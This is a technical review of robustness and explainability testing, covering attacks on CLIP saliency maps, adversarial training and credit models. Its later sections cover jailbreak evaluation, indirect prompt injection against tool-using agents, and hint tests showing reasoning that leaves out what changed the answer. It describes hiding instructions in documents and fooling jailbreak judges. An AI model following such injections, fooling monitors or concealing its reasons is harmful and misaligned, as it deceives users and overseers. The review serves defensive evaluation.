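CLIP is a model that matches images with text. It turns each into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and labels an image with the text whose embedding is most similar. Comparing the text with separate patches of the image gives a heat map of where the match is strongest. *Right Predictions, Misleading Explanations* (Babadi and Karimipour, 2026) presents X-Shift, an attack designed to move this map. In one example, CLIP still labels the picture "bench", but the attack shifts the heat map towards the ground.

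The attacker repeatedly adjusts the image to make selected patches more similar to the word "ground" and other patches less similar. Other parts of the objective keep the original label, make the target word fit each patch better than other words do, and concentrate the map in fewer places. Babadi and Karimipour call this a grey-box attack, but it needs gradients, so in practice the attacker needs a copy of the model. CLIP's parameters are public, so an attacker can get one.

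Researchers tested three versions of CLIP and measured the overlap between the highest-ranked patches before and after the attack. They divided the number of patches in both sets by the number in at least one. If the two sets are the same size and a share s of the patches remains after the attack, the overlap is s ÷ (2 − s), so the published figures can be converted into the share of patches that remained.

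| Images | Overlap across the three versions | Share of top patches that stayed |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 0.450 to 0.551 | 62% to 71% |
| MS-COCO | 0.556 to 0.611 | 71% to 76% |
| Flickr30k | 0.727 to 0.867 | 84% to 93% |

The attack therefore moved about a third of the top patches on ImageNet and far fewer on Flickr30k. The effect is real but falls well short of supporting the paper's conclusion that an attacker can manipulate the explanations arbitrarily. Images designed to fool one version of CLIP had a weaker effect on the others, with overlaps of 0.588 to 0.857.

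The evidence that the prediction stayed the same also needs care. In the main results, no label's probability changed by more than 0.004, but even smaller changes can alter the label. In a separate comparison, the fast gradient sign method changed CLIP's label while moving the probabilities by at most 0.0016. That comparison checked the label directly, and X-Shift preserved it in both cases tested, with a budget of 4/255. The ordinary attacks changed the label and moved the map further than X-Shift did, but with a budget of 128/255. A comparison at equal budgets would have shown more clearly what X-Shift adds.

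Babadi and Karimipour also tested the attack without the part of the objective that targets the explanation. According to their figures, this changed the map slightly more than the full attack did, although they conclude the opposite. They did not test any defences. It is also unclear how far results for images apply to other data. In *A View on Vulnerabilites*, Pachl, Langer and colleagues (2025) list time series and graphs among the kinds of data that have received little research of this sort.

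### When stability helps the attacker

Most of the defences are designed to keep an explanation the same when the input changes slightly. Noppel points out that this can help an attacker who wants to change the prediction without changing the explanation. If a sticker makes a network classify a stop sign as a speed limit sign, a very stable explanation will highlight the same part of the sign as before, and an analyst will see nothing unusual.

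The defender could instead require the explanation to change noticeably whenever the prediction does. But this would help an attacker who wants to change both, because a very different explanation would then look normal. Noppel concludes that protecting against one attacker may conflict with protecting against another, but does not settle how serious the conflict is.

The lender therefore has to match the stability test to the threat. To protect applicants from arbitrary reasons, it can limit the comparison of explanations to similar applications that receive the same decision. To catch someone tampering with applications, it should also compare similar pairs that receive different decisions and check that the explanation points to the figure that changed the decision.

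## What is learned by testing robustness and explanations together?

A joint test shows whether a model's decisions and its explanations fail in the same cases, which two separate tests cannot show. Suppose a lender runs a simulated attack on 100 applications, and 80 decisions and 80 explanations stay the same. The number of applications where both stay the same could be anywhere from 60 to 80. If it is 80, every changed explanation comes with a changed decision. If it is 60, then 20 applicants keep their decision but get a different explanation, and another 20 get a new decision with the old explanation.

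### Four possible outcomes

For each attacked input, the tester records whether the prediction changed and whether the explanation changed by more than a limit set in advance.

| Prediction | Explanation | The model | The explanation method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holds | Holds | Withstood this attack | Stable here, but possibly wrong |
| Holds | Changes | May rely on different features at the two inputs | If the model does not, the method is unstable or an attacker has fooled it |
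| Changes | Holds | Vulnerable to this attack | Right if the same features matter on both sides of the cut-off; otherwise it may ignore the model, or a backdoor may be hiding its trigger |
| Changes | Changes | Vulnerable to this attack | Right if it points to whatever changed the decision; otherwise unstable too |

Even when both hold, the tester needs to test faithfulness. *Explanation-Guided Adversarial Training for Robust and Interpretable Models* (2026) points out that an attribution map can be very stable and still highlight a misleading region.

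Which row a case falls into depends on how much the tester allows the explanation to change. When the attacker moved the applicant at (0.6, 0.2, 0.5) to (0.54, 0.26, 0.44), the decision changed from approval to refusal. The attributions, measured against the average applicant, went from 0.2, 0.9 and 0 to 0.08, 0.72 and −0.06. Debt still ranks first, so a tester who looks only at the top feature would record the explanation as unchanged, while one who allows each attribution to move by at most 0.1 would record it as changed.

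Neither version explains the refusal, because low debt counts in the applicant's favour in both. Comparing the attacked application with the original is more useful. The score fell by 0.36, of which debt accounts for 0.18, income for 0.12 and tenure for 0.06.

An attack aimed at the decision does not search for the worst change in the explanation, so it will find too few cases in the second row. The tester also has to attack the explanation directly.

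### Is the model or the explanation method at fault?

*Rethinking Robustness* (2025) argues that testers should judge an attribution method separately from the model's resistance to attack. The usual stability measures rely on the assumption that a model processes two inputs similarly if they look alike or have close numerical values. This assumption fails for a model that is easy to attack, so the attribution method is scored as unstable for correctly showing that the model processes the two inputs differently.

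A tester can separate the two causes by first running the explanation method twice on the same unaltered input. LIME and many versions of SHAP use random samples, so the two explanations may differ. If they agree, the tester can then check the explanations of the original and altered inputs for faithfulness, as with the couple who swapped incomes. If both are faithful, a new explanation method would not help, but a different model might.

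### How adversarial training works

Adversarial training, the usual defence for image classifiers, adjusts a model's parameters, θ, to reduce the average of the worst loss that an attacker could cause:

minimize over θ the average of max L(x + δ, y; θ), where no entry of δ is larger than ε

For each batch of examples, the developer runs an attack, usually PGD, to find a change δ that raises the loss as much as possible. The developer then adjusts the parameters to reduce the loss on the attacked examples, which keep their correct labels, and attacks the updated model on the next batch.

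Adversarial training discourages a model from using weakly predictive features. Suppose the lender adds a fourth feature, which averages 0.51 for borrowers who repaid and 0.49 for those who defaulted. With a weight of w, the feature separates the two groups by 0.02w. An attacker with a budget of 0.05 can move each group 0.05w towards the other, or 0.1w in total. The feature therefore helps a little in ordinary training but does more harm than good in adversarial training, which pushes its weight towards zero. A feature that separated the groups by 0.3w would still help. The trained model relies on fewer features, so its explanations are shorter.

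But resistance to attack does not show which features those are. An attacker can change the score by at most 6ε in both Model A, the lender's original formula, and Model B, which ignores tenure. The two models give every past customer the same score, so adversarial training on those customers does not favor either model and could produce one that uses tenure or one that ignores it.

### Early evidence that robust models have clearer explanations

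Ross and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Improving the Adversarial Robustness and Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*, suggested that noisy gradient maps and weakness to attack have the same cause. An attacker follows the gradient, so if the gradient is large at some background pixel, the model is sensitive to that pixel. An explanation method that smooths the map may hide a real weakness. They proposed changing the model instead, by adding a penalty on the size of the gradient to the training loss:

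loss + λ × (length of the loss's gradient)²

The penalty dates from the early 1990s, and λ sets its strength. Ross and Doshi-Velez tested it on small networks that read digits and letters, and ran a pilot study in which 11 people chose the most plausible label for attacked images. With handwritten digits, people chose the attacker's false label for 16.4% of the images made to fool the penalized network, compared with 2.0% of those made to fool an ordinary network. To fool the penalized network, the attack more often had to make an image that looked like another digit to people.

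The pilot study did not cover explanations. Ross and Doshi-Velez compared the gradient maps only by eye and say they can make no quantitative claim about them. The maps of adversarially trained networks looked only slightly clearer to them than those of ordinary networks, though they had used the single-step FGSM attack in training. According to *Scaleable input gradient regularization for adversarial robustness* (2019), earlier evidence for the penalty as a defence was mixed, and the penalty had not matched adversarial training with multi-step attacks.

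Tsipras and colleagues then noticed that adversarially trained networks had saliency maps in which structures from the photograph reappeared, and called this an unexpected benefit. Etmann, Lunz and colleagues (2019), in *On the Connection Between Adversarial Robustness and Saliency Map Interpretability*, describe that finding and try to measure the effect. Their measure, alignment, compares an input x with the gradient g of the model's score:

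alignment = |x · g| / ‖g‖

For a weighted sum with no constant, alignment equals robustness, the length of the shortest change that reverses the decision. Adding a constant can make the two differ. The credit applicant at (0.6, 0.2, 0.5) has an alignment of 1.1 ÷ √14, or 0.29, but a change of length 0.08 reverses the decision. The average applicant at (0.5, 0.5, 0.5) has an alignment of zero, but reversing the decision takes a change of length 0.21.

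Etmann and colleagues trained 16 networks on handwritten digits and seven on ImageNet, varying the strength of the gradient penalty. Networks with higher median robustness also had higher median alignment, although alignment levelled off on the digits. Within a single digit network, images that were harder to attack had clearly better-aligned maps, but within a single ImageNet network there was no visible correlation. So a more robust network is likely to have better-aligned maps on average, but a user can't infer that a photograph's map is well aligned from how hard the photograph is to attack.

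They also warn against treating alignment as interpretability, because alignment depends on details such as how the computer stores colours. A more basic problem is that a map that just copied the photograph would have the highest possible alignment.

### Clearer maps and more faithful maps

Srinivas and Bordt (2023), in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, offer an explanation for the clearer maps. Most small changes to a photograph add speckle, and only a few lead towards another realistic photograph. If a model hardly responds to the unrealistic changes, its gradient points mainly along the realistic ones, so the gradient looks like part of a picture. They found that this kind of robustness correlated well with how natural the gradients looked. They also describe excessive robustness, which goes beyond that of an ideal classifier.

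In the lender's records, for example, past customers always have equal income and tenure, so a realistic change moves both together. A model with weights of 1.5, −3 and 1.5 gives those customers the same scores as Models A and B, but its score doesn't change if income rises and tenure falls by the same amount. It is also the hardest of the three to attack when the budget limits the ℓ2 length of the change. Its gradient looks the most natural because it gives income and tenure equal weight, but it is no more accurate as an explanation, since all three gradients are exactly right for their own models.

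What can improve is how well a gradient supports the conclusions that people draw from it. People usually assume that the pixels with the largest gradients are the ones that identify the object. Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021), in *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, tested this assumption with a variant of ROAR:

1. Rank the pixels of every image by the size of the model's gradient.
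2. Make one copy of the data that keeps only the top-ranked share of pixels, and another that keeps only the same share from the bottom.
3. Train a new network on each copy and subtract the second network's accuracy from the first's.

A random ranking should score about zero, and a negative score means the pixels ranked as unimportant were more useful than those ranked as important. On four image collections, the gradients of adversarially trained networks passed this test consistently, while those of ordinary networks sometimes failed badly.

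This test shares ROAR's weakness of judging a retrained network, so Shah and colleagues also built images in which they knew which part mattered. Each has a handwritten digit in one half and a meaningless square pattern in the other, and the digit is sometimes at the top and sometimes at the bottom. Ordinary networks had large gradients in both halves, while robust networks had them only around the digit. Shah and colleagues call the ordinary networks' fault feature leakage, because the gradient highlights places where the digit appears in other images. They prove that it occurs in a simplified version of the task. The ordinary network's gradient still correctly measures its sensitivity to the square pattern, but a reader would wrongly conclude that the pattern helps to identify the digit.

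This is good evidence that adversarial training can make gradients more informative, not just neater. Newer results are less clear. Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026), in *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, compared ordinary networks with adversarially trained ones and with a third kind that also blurs the signals in an early layer. They measured faithfulness with a deletion test and asked 65 graduate students with computer vision experience to rate plain gradient maps for Fashion-MNIST (clothing images) and CIFAR-10 from 1 to 5.

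| Training | Trust rating | Faithfulness, clothing | Faithfulness, CIFAR-10 | Accuracy, clothing | Accuracy, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 2.02 | 0.22 | 0.20 | 89.9% | 90.9% |
| Adversarial | 3.08 | 0.21 | 0.23 | 79.9% | 80.5% |
| Adversarial with blurring | 3.14 | 0.23 | 0.24 | 80.3% | 80.8% |

Adversarial training raised the students' trust ratings by about one point on the five-point scale, but faithfulness hardly changed and accuracy on unattacked images fell by about ten percentage points. Across all three image collections in the study and two explanation methods, adversarial training raised faithfulness in three comparisons, lowered it in two and left it unchanged in one. The students' ratings are therefore a poor guide to which network deserves more trust. The explanation maps became more concentrated in a few pixels, which is probably much of what the students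 liked.

Medical images provide some counterexamples. In *Improving Interpretability in Medical Imaging Diagnosis using Adversarial Training* (2020), some maps from robust networks highlight dark regions or other artefacts, and one mainly highlights irrelevant hairs. Networks trained in the same way from different random numbers also gave noticeably different maps. The paper attributes these differences to the saliency methods, but underspecification could also cause them, and then each map may be correct for its own network.

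### Do robust models have more stable explanations?

Whether adversarial training makes explanations more stable depends on how the tester measures stability. When Bhusal and colleagues added random noise that left the prediction unchanged, the explanation maps of adversarially trained networks kept their structure better than those of ordinary networks, and blurring helped further. They then used relative output stability, which divides the relative change in the explanation by the change in the model's raw scores, so lower is better. Adversarial training worsened this measure for plain gradient maps on all three datasets, raising it from 11.03 to 13.12 on the clothing images and from 2.33 to 2.55 on CIFAR-10. Blurring then reduced it to 11.77 on the clothing images but only to 2.54 on CIFAR-10.

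Bhusal and colleagues interpret this as a trade-off, but part of the result may come from dividing by the change in scores. Suppose noise changes an ordinary network's explanation by 10% and its raw scores by 0.5, for a ratio of 0.2. If the same noise changes a robust network's explanation by 6% and its scores by 0.2, the ratio is 0.3. The robust network has the worse ratio even though its explanation changed less, because adversarial training reduced the change in its scores by a larger proportion. Testers should publish both changes as well as the ratio.

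Explanations may also respond differently to a deliberate attack than to noise. In *Are Classification Robustness and Explanation Robustness Really Strongly Correlated?*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2024) attacked CIFAR-10 images to make one image's explanation resemble another's. They used 150 images (22,350 ordered pairs) and networks with different amounts of adversarial training. The figures below give the average distance between the altered explanation and its target, in units of 10⁻⁷.

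| Weight on resisting attack | Accuracy under attack | Distance before | Distance after | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.00% | 10.375 | 6.206 | 40% |
| 0.5 | 23.57% | 16.635 | 10.640 | 36% |
| 2 | 31.77% | 17.290 | 10.965 | 37% |
| 10 | 34.87% | 18.643 | 11.592 | 38% |

After the attack, the most robust network's explanations were almost twice as far from the target as the ordinary network's. They were also further away before the attack, which closed a similar share of the distance in every network, so most of the difference comes from the starting distance rather than from better protection.

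Chen and colleagues devised a training method that made explanations easier to attack without changing the accuracy of predictions under attack. Explanations can therefore become less robust even when predictions do not, but the result does not show how often this happens in ordinary development. A developer who has used adversarial training still has to test the explanations.

### A credit model in calm and stressed markets

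In *Conditional Adversarial Fragility in Financial Machine Learning under Macroeconomic Stress*, Baviskar (2025) tested predictions and explanations together on loans that Lending Club handled in 2014 and 2015. The study grouped the loans by the level of the VIX, an index of expected swings in share prices, when they were made. The 166,027 loans made when the index was below 15 count as calm, and the 100,976 made when it was above 20 count as stressed. Baviskar left out the rest, trained a separate model on each group and tested each model on 2,000 loans. The models add up the outputs of many small decision trees. The attack was PGD with ten steps and an ℓ∞ budget of 0.1.

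One measure is AUROC, the chance that the model gives a randomly chosen defaulter a higher predicted risk than a randomly chosen borrower who repaid. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1.

| Measure | Calm, before | Calm, attacked | Stressed, before | Stressed, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 1.0000 | 0.9554 | 1.0000 | 0.9123 |
| Accuracy | 99.85% | 59.40% | 99.70% | 61.55% |
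| Defaulters missed when the model flags the riskier half | 0.9% | 2.3% | 1.6% | 5.8% |
| Expected loss per loan | $157.12 | $491.03 | $161.80 | $481.85 |

Baviskar concludes that stress nearly doubles the damage, because AUROC fell by 0.0877 in the stressed group and 0.0446 in the calm one. The rate of missed defaulters also rose almost three times as much in the stressed group. But the conclusion depends on the measure, since accuracy and expected loss worsened slightly more in the calm group, as did the rate of missed defaulters when the model flagged only the riskiest 10%.

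The expected loss is each loan's predicted chance of default multiplied by the money at risk. It tripled because the attacked models predicted more defaults, not because anyone lost money. About 40% of decisions were wrong after the attack, but only 17% to 18% of borrowers had defaulted. More than half of the errors must therefore have been predictions of default for borrowers who had not defaulted.

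Several features of the design weaken the comparison between calm and stress. Each group of loans has its own model, so the difference may come from the models rather than the market. Baviskar could have checked this by testing each model on the other group's loans. The United States was not in recession in either year, so "stress" here means volatile share markets. A tree model's output moves in jumps, so the tiny changes Baviskar used to estimate gradients would often have no effect, as with the lender who rounds its figures. The attack clearly did damage, but a method suited to trees might do more damage and might affect the two groups differently.

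The perfect AUROC before the attack is the most worrying figure, because real defaults are rarely so predictable. Baviskar attributes it to features that separate the two kinds of borrower very well, but a more likely cause is that the data included something recorded after the loan had gone wrong, such as money recovered from the borrower. If so, the test is little evidence of how a model would perform with only the information available before the loan is made.

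### The Semantic Robustness Index

Baviskar used a Semantic Robustness Index to compare the SHAP values before and after the attack. The index averages three numbers: the cosine similarity of the two sets of values, the correlation between their rankings, and a language model's rating of how consistent the explanations are when put into words. A value of 1 means nothing changed.

| Group | Cosine similarity | Rank correlation | Language model's rating | Index |
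|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calm | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.90 |
| Stressed | 0.73 | 0.64 | 0.67 | 0.68 |

The index is 24.4% lower in the stressed group than in the calm group. Baviskar compares this with the 8.77% fall in AUROC and concludes that attacks disrupt a model's reasoning more than its predictions, and earlier. However, the 24.4% is the difference between the two groups under attack, while the 8.77% is the change in the stressed group from before the attack to after it.

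The published figures allow comparisons of the same kind:

| Comparison | Fall in AUROC | Fall in the index |
|---|---|---|
| From calm to stressed, both attacked | 4.5% | 24.4% |
| Calm, before and after the attack | 4.5% | 10% |
| Stressed, before and after the attack | 8.8% | 32% |

The index falls further each time, so correcting the error does not reverse the result. But the scales still differ, because AUROC can lose only half its value before the model is guessing. Accuracy in the stressed group also fell by 38%, more than the index did. An attack at a single budget cannot show that explanations fail first. To show that, a tester would have to raise ε gradually from zero and record when the explanations and the predictions each passed a limit.

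An average over all the loans also mixes the four outcomes. At least 38% of the decisions in the stressed group changed, and a faithful explanation should often change along with the decision. Supporting the claim that explanations shift while predictions hold requires a separate index for the loans whose decision stayed the same. Baviskar presents the index as exploratory and suggests using it to pick cases for human review. That use is reasonable if the lender first measures how much random noise alone lowers the index.

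### A trust score with its sign reversed

The Semantic Robustness Index measures only stability. In *A Formal Methodological Framework for Auditing Robustness and Fidelity in Explainable AI*, Ralinirina, Ralaivao and colleagues (2026) define a Trust Score as the plain average of stability and faithfulness. They tested it on 253 records, each with 83 features, about food security in the regions of Madagascar. They trained six models to predict the level of malnutrition and explained each with SHAP and LIME.

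For stability, they added random noise to 30 test records, ten times each, and measured how much the explanations changed. Nobody searched for the worst case, so a high score does not show that an explanation would survive an attack. For faithfulness, they replaced the top-ranked features with their averages and calculated

fidelity = 1 − |f(x) − f(x without top features)| / |f(x)|

The formula gives an explanation the highest fidelity when removing its top features does not change the prediction. The paper says the opposite, that a result near 1 means "ablating the top features noticeably shifts the prediction". If a prediction of 0.9 falls to 0.3 without the top features, fidelity is 1 − 0.6 ÷ 0.9, or 0.33. If it falls only to 0.88, fidelity is 0.98. These calculations leave out a tiny number that the published formula adds to the denominator to avoid division by zero.

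On the credit formula, an explanation that ranked tenure first for the applicant at (0.6, 0.2, 0.5) would get a perfect 1, because setting tenure to its average leaves the applicant's score at 0.3. Ranking income first would get 0.33, and ranking debt first, which is correct, would get −2.

Ralinirina and colleagues make the same mistake when interpreting their results. For a neural network explained by LIME, removing three features changed the prediction by only about 1.6%, giving a fidelity of 0.984, yet they conclude that those three features are important to the network.

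Reversing the sign changes the ranking considerably. If faithfulness is instead the relative change in the prediction, |f(x) − f(x without top features)| / |f(x)|, the published figures give these scores:

| Model and explanation method | Published score | Rank of 12 | Score with the sign reversed | Rank of 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simplified random forest, SHAP | 0.871 | 1 | 0.55 | 4 |
| Neural network, LIME | 0.812 | 5 | 0.43 | 12 |
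| XGBoost, SHAP | 0.799 | 7 | 0.68 | 1 |
| XGBoost, LIME | 0.640 | 12 | 0.52 | 5 |

XGBoost, the new winner, is no more convincing. It is also built from decision trees, and for some records SHAP gave all its features a contribution of zero. Ralinirina and colleagues call these explanations degenerate. To compare them, they added a tiny constant to every contribution, which turns a list of zeros into equal shares for all 83 features. If the contributions are still all zero after noise is added, the shares are identical and the stability score is perfect.

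XGBoost's fidelity also stayed at about 0.62 whether they removed 3 features or 82. They take this to mean that the measure has stopped working because the model is overconfident. But fidelity would also stay constant if the top three features carried all the influence, and the explanation would then be very good. Removing the three lowest-ranked features, or three at random, would help show which interpretation is right.

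A tester can catch mistakes of this kind by trying a composite score on a model whose outputs have known reasons, such as the credit formula, before using it on a real model. The correct explanation should score better than the same explanation in reverse order, and both should differ from a random one in the expected direction, a check the Trust Score would have failed.

Even with a correct formula, averaging lets high stability offset low faithfulness. An explanation that never changes and has nothing to do with the model would score 1 for stability and 0 for faithfulness. Its average would be 0.5, the same as for an explanation that scores 0.5 on both. A lender that wants both qualities should set a minimum for each.

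## How do the tests carry over to language models?

Testers attack a language model in the same basic way they attack a credit model, but the input and output are text, so "small change" and "wrong output" need new definitions. A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It usually picks each new token partly at random, so the same attack may fail on one try and succeed on another.

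### Budgets for text

Because a tester can't add 0.06 to a word, the closest equivalent of ε is edit distance, the fewest tokens one must insert, delete or replace to turn one text into another. *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders* (Li, Srinivas and colleagues, 2025) uses a budget of one token, on the assumption that texts a few edits apart have similar meanings. This is often true, but deleting "not" from "has not repaid the loan" reverses the meaning with one edit, so a tester still has to check that the correct answer has stayed the same.

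Many attacks on language models have no size limit. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (Robey, 2024) covers attacks with and without one. Its image tests limit the size of the change to the common budget of 8/255. In a jailbreak, a user writes a prompt to get content that the model should refuse to produce, and the prompt can be any text. The threat model therefore has to limit other things, such as the attacker's knowledge and number of attempts.

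The measured success rate can depend more on the number of attempts per request than on the attack. Suppose each attempt has a 2% chance of working on any of 100 harmful requests. A tester who tries each request once expects a success rate of 2%, while one who tries each request 50 times and counts it as a success if any attempt works expects 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%. If the attack instead always works on two of the requests and never on the others, both testers get 2%.

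Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that many published comparisons of attack success rates are unsound for reasons like this. Using 100 harmful prompts, they varied the temperature, a setting for how random the model's choices are. The average success rate per attempt stayed mostly flat except at the highest temperatures, but the rates for individual prompts became much more varied. They say that a comparison must use the same kind of quantity on both sides and measure it validly. The tester should state what counts as success, which requests the test represents, and the conditions under which the attacker works.

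### Judging harmful answers

Testers can check an image classifier's answer against a label. When they send a language model a harmful request, someone has to read the answer and decide whether the attack worked. For tests with thousands of answers, testers use an automated judge, usually another language model.

Early judges counted an attack as successful if the answer didn't begin with a standard refusal phrase, so they counted rambling, useless answers as successes. Later judges check for harmful content, apply a rubric, or break the request into smaller questions and score the answer to each.

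Two properties of the judge determine how far it distorts the result. Precision is the share of the answers it marks as successes that people also call successes, and recall is the share of real successes that it finds. Together they give

measured success rate = true success rate × recall ÷ precision

*How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (Gao, 2026) compared automated judges with human votes on 596 answers. A classifier trained for the task had a precision of 0.835 and a recall of 0.974. Three general language models had precisions of 0.81 to 0.94, but their recall ranged from 0.06 to 0.65. If 40 of 100 answers were harmful and these figures held, the measured attack success rate would be 47% with the classifier, about 3% with the language model that had the lowest recall, and about 30% with the one that had the highest.

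Gao also attacked the judges by adding harmless framing around harmful answers. This reversed the language-model judges' verdicts in 57% to 100% of cases, even though the harmful part was unchanged. A low attack success rate may therefore mean that the attack fooled the judge rather than that the model resisted.

Mu (2026), in *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*, tested six judges on two collections that people had labelled. One of them, JailMeter-Eva, has 330 answers, of which 73 are real successes. A judge that always said "failed" would be right 78% of the time on it, so accuracy is a poor measure here. The published figures imply these counts for three of the judges:

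| Judge | Accuracy | Real successes found, of 73 | Failures marked as successes, of 257 |
|---|---|---|---|
| JADES, which splits the request into parts | 95.2% | 67 | 10 |
| StrongREJECT, which uses a rubric | 93.0% | 65 | 15 |
| JailbreakBench, which gives one overall verdict | 85.5% | 55 | 30 |

The JailbreakBench judge would give a success rate of 26%, close to the true 22%, because its false positives and false negatives partly cancel out, though they might not on another attack.

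JADES also came first on the other collection, though its developers had built that one. StrongREJECT's good result is less certain. *JailMeter* (2026), which introduced the 330 answers, reports that StrongREJECT found only 25.71% of the real successes, compared with the 89% implied by Mu's figures. *JailMeter* attributes the low figure to an overly abstract rubric, but the same rubric worked well when Mu applied it with a different language model. Testers therefore need to report the model behind a judge as well as the judge's name, and preferably its precision and recall on a sample labelled by people.

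### Instructions hidden in documents

A system that lets a language model use tools, for example to search files, send email or change a record, is called an agent. In an indirect prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in something the agent will read, such as a letter that a loan applicant uploads. When a user asks for a summary of the letter, the agent could follow the hidden instructions and change the application's status.

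This failure is easier to score than a harmful answer because the agent leaves a log of its actions. *Silent Failures in Agentic Security Evaluation* (2026) counts an attack as successful only if the agent uses the attacker's chosen tool with the attacker's chosen details. If the lender's agent normally sends emails, for example, an email is evidence of a successful attack only if it goes to the attacker's address. Testers also have to confirm that the hidden text was in the document and that the agent had everything it needed for its ordinary task. Otherwise, the attack may fail because the test is broken, and the agent will look secure.

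A low attack success rate is also worthless if the agent no longer completes its tasks. AgentDojo, a collection of 97 tasks and 629 attack cases in settings such as email and online banking, therefore uses three scores, as *IPIGuard* (2025) describes: the share of tasks completed without an attack, the share completed under attack, and the share of attacks that reach their goal. A defence that made the agent refuse every task would score zero on all three, which is a perfect result on the third but the worst possible on the first two.

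*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition in which 464 people made 271,588 attempts to attack 13 models, most of them from 2025. In most scenarios, an attack counted as successful only if a program confirmed that the agent had carried out the harmful action and a language model judged that the agent's final message hid this from the user.

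Every model failed at least sometimes. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The percentages depend heavily on what the organizers counted:

- Gemini 2.5 Pro carried out the harmful action in about 16% of attempts. Only about 53% of those also passed the second check, which gives the 8.5%.
- Participants asked for a verdict on only 67,634 attempts, and the rest counted as failures. The 8,648 successes are 3.2% of all attempts but 12.8% of those judged.
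- Claude Opus 4.5 failed at least once in 13 of 37 scenarios, despite its low rate per attempt. Gemini 2.5 Pro failed in all 37.

Dziemian and colleagues call their rates an upper bound for single-turn attacks, because participants could see the whole conversation and knew which action to aim for. Real attackers would usually know less. But the rates also depend on the participants' skill, and a few skilled people disproportionately influenced the results, so a more skilled group might have done better. The order of the models is probably more reliable than the percentages, since a similar number of people attacked most of the models. The co-authors include staff from several of the companies whose models were tested.

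### The hint test for stated reasoning

Many language models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. The model produces this reasoning in the same way as any other text, and it may leave out what decided the answer even though it looks like an explanation.

The hint test checks for one such omission. Suppose a lender uses a language model to review applications.

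1. Ask the model to review an application, and record its answer and reasoning.
2. Add a hint that favours a different answer, such as "The branch manager expects a refusal", and ask again.
3. Keep only the cases in which the answer changed to the one in the hint.
4. Count how many of these mention the hint in the reasoning as something that affected the answer.

If the hint changes 30 of 100 decisions and the reasoning acknowledges it in 12 of those, the acknowledgement rate is 12 ÷ 30, or 40%. The other 18 applicants would get reasons that leave out the manager.

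*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) traces the method to Turpin and colleagues (2023), who added biasing features to prompts, such as an answer attributed to an expert, and found that models changed their answers without mentioning these features. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Yanda Chen, Benton and colleagues, 2025) then tested models trained to reason at length by putting six kinds of hint into multiple-choice questions. When a hint changed its answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of the time.

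Young repeated the test on 12 models with public parameters, using 498 questions and similar hints, each pointing to a wrong answer. The models acknowledged the hints at rates from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and the rates were not strongly related to model size. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8%, almost twice its earlier result. This difference does not show that DeepSeek-R1 became more likely to disclose its reasons, because Young's hints were more explicit, the judge used a broader definition of acknowledgement, and the model itself may have changed.

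Young also had the same 10,276 changed answers checked in two ways. One used Claude Sonnet 4 as the judge. The other first searched for telltale words, such as "professor", and then sent the remaining cases to three language models.

| Hint | Changed answers | Acknowledged, Claude Sonnet 4 | Acknowledged, word search and panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's supposed earlier answer | 650 | 35.5% | 68.6% |
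| An expert's opinion | 2,034 | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Answer in the question's metadata | 1,531 | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| Answer the automatic grader expects | 2,829 | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Answer from a key obtained without permission | 3,232 | 79.4% | 88.4% |

An expert's opinion is the second least acknowledged hint when Claude Sonnet 4 judges the reasoning, but the most acknowledged according to the word search. The word search counts any mention of the hint, whereas Claude Sonnet 4 had to decide whether the reasoning depended on it. If the reasoning mentions the professor's view but claims to reach the same answer independently, the word search would probably count the hint as acknowledged and Claude Sonnet 4 would not.

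The acknowledgement rate also does not show how often a model follows hints. Qwen3.5-27B followed 44.6% of hints and acknowledged 68.3% of those it followed, while Seed-1.6-Flash followed 22.4% and acknowledged 39.7%. Seed-1.6-Flash looks much worse on the published measure, even though hints changed each model's answer without acknowledgement in about 14% of cases.

Some answers may also have changed by chance. Young ran each question once without a hint and turned down the randomness, which reduces this problem but may not remove it. Running each question twice without a hint would show how often the answer changes to the hinted option by chance.

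A model may acknowledge a hint in its reasoning without mentioning it to the user. A rough word search found signs of the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the final answers. If the lender shows applicants only the final answer, the tests should examine that answer.

### Is an omission unfaithful?

In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) object that the hint test mistakes incomplete explanations for false ones. A short text can't describe everything that happens inside a large network, so reasoning may leave out the hint but still describe part of what led to the answer.

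They began with three small models, for which the hint test classed at least 80% of the reasoning texts as unfaithful. They then replaced each of these texts with three dots. If the answer changed, the reasoning had contributed to the original answer. The answer changed in more than 20% of cases in many settings, and in up to 60% for one model and hint.

A further experiment separated two ways a hint could affect the model's answer. Let p(x, c) be the probability that the model gives the hinted answer, given input x and reasoning c. Adding the hint changes x to x′ and c to c′.

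direct effect = p(x′, c) − p(x, c)

indirect effect = p(x, c′) − p(x, c)

Suppose the lender's model has a 20% chance of refusing an applicant, given the plain application and its original reasoning. Adding the manager's hint but keeping that reasoning raises the chance to 50%, a direct effect of 30 points. Leaving out the hint but using the reasoning the model wrote after seeing it raises the chance from 20% to 60%, an indirect effect of 40 points. In the small models, an expert's opinion had an indirect effect on the answers in every set of questions, even though the reasoning did not mention the expert. The reasoning therefore influenced the answers rather than only justifying them afterwards.

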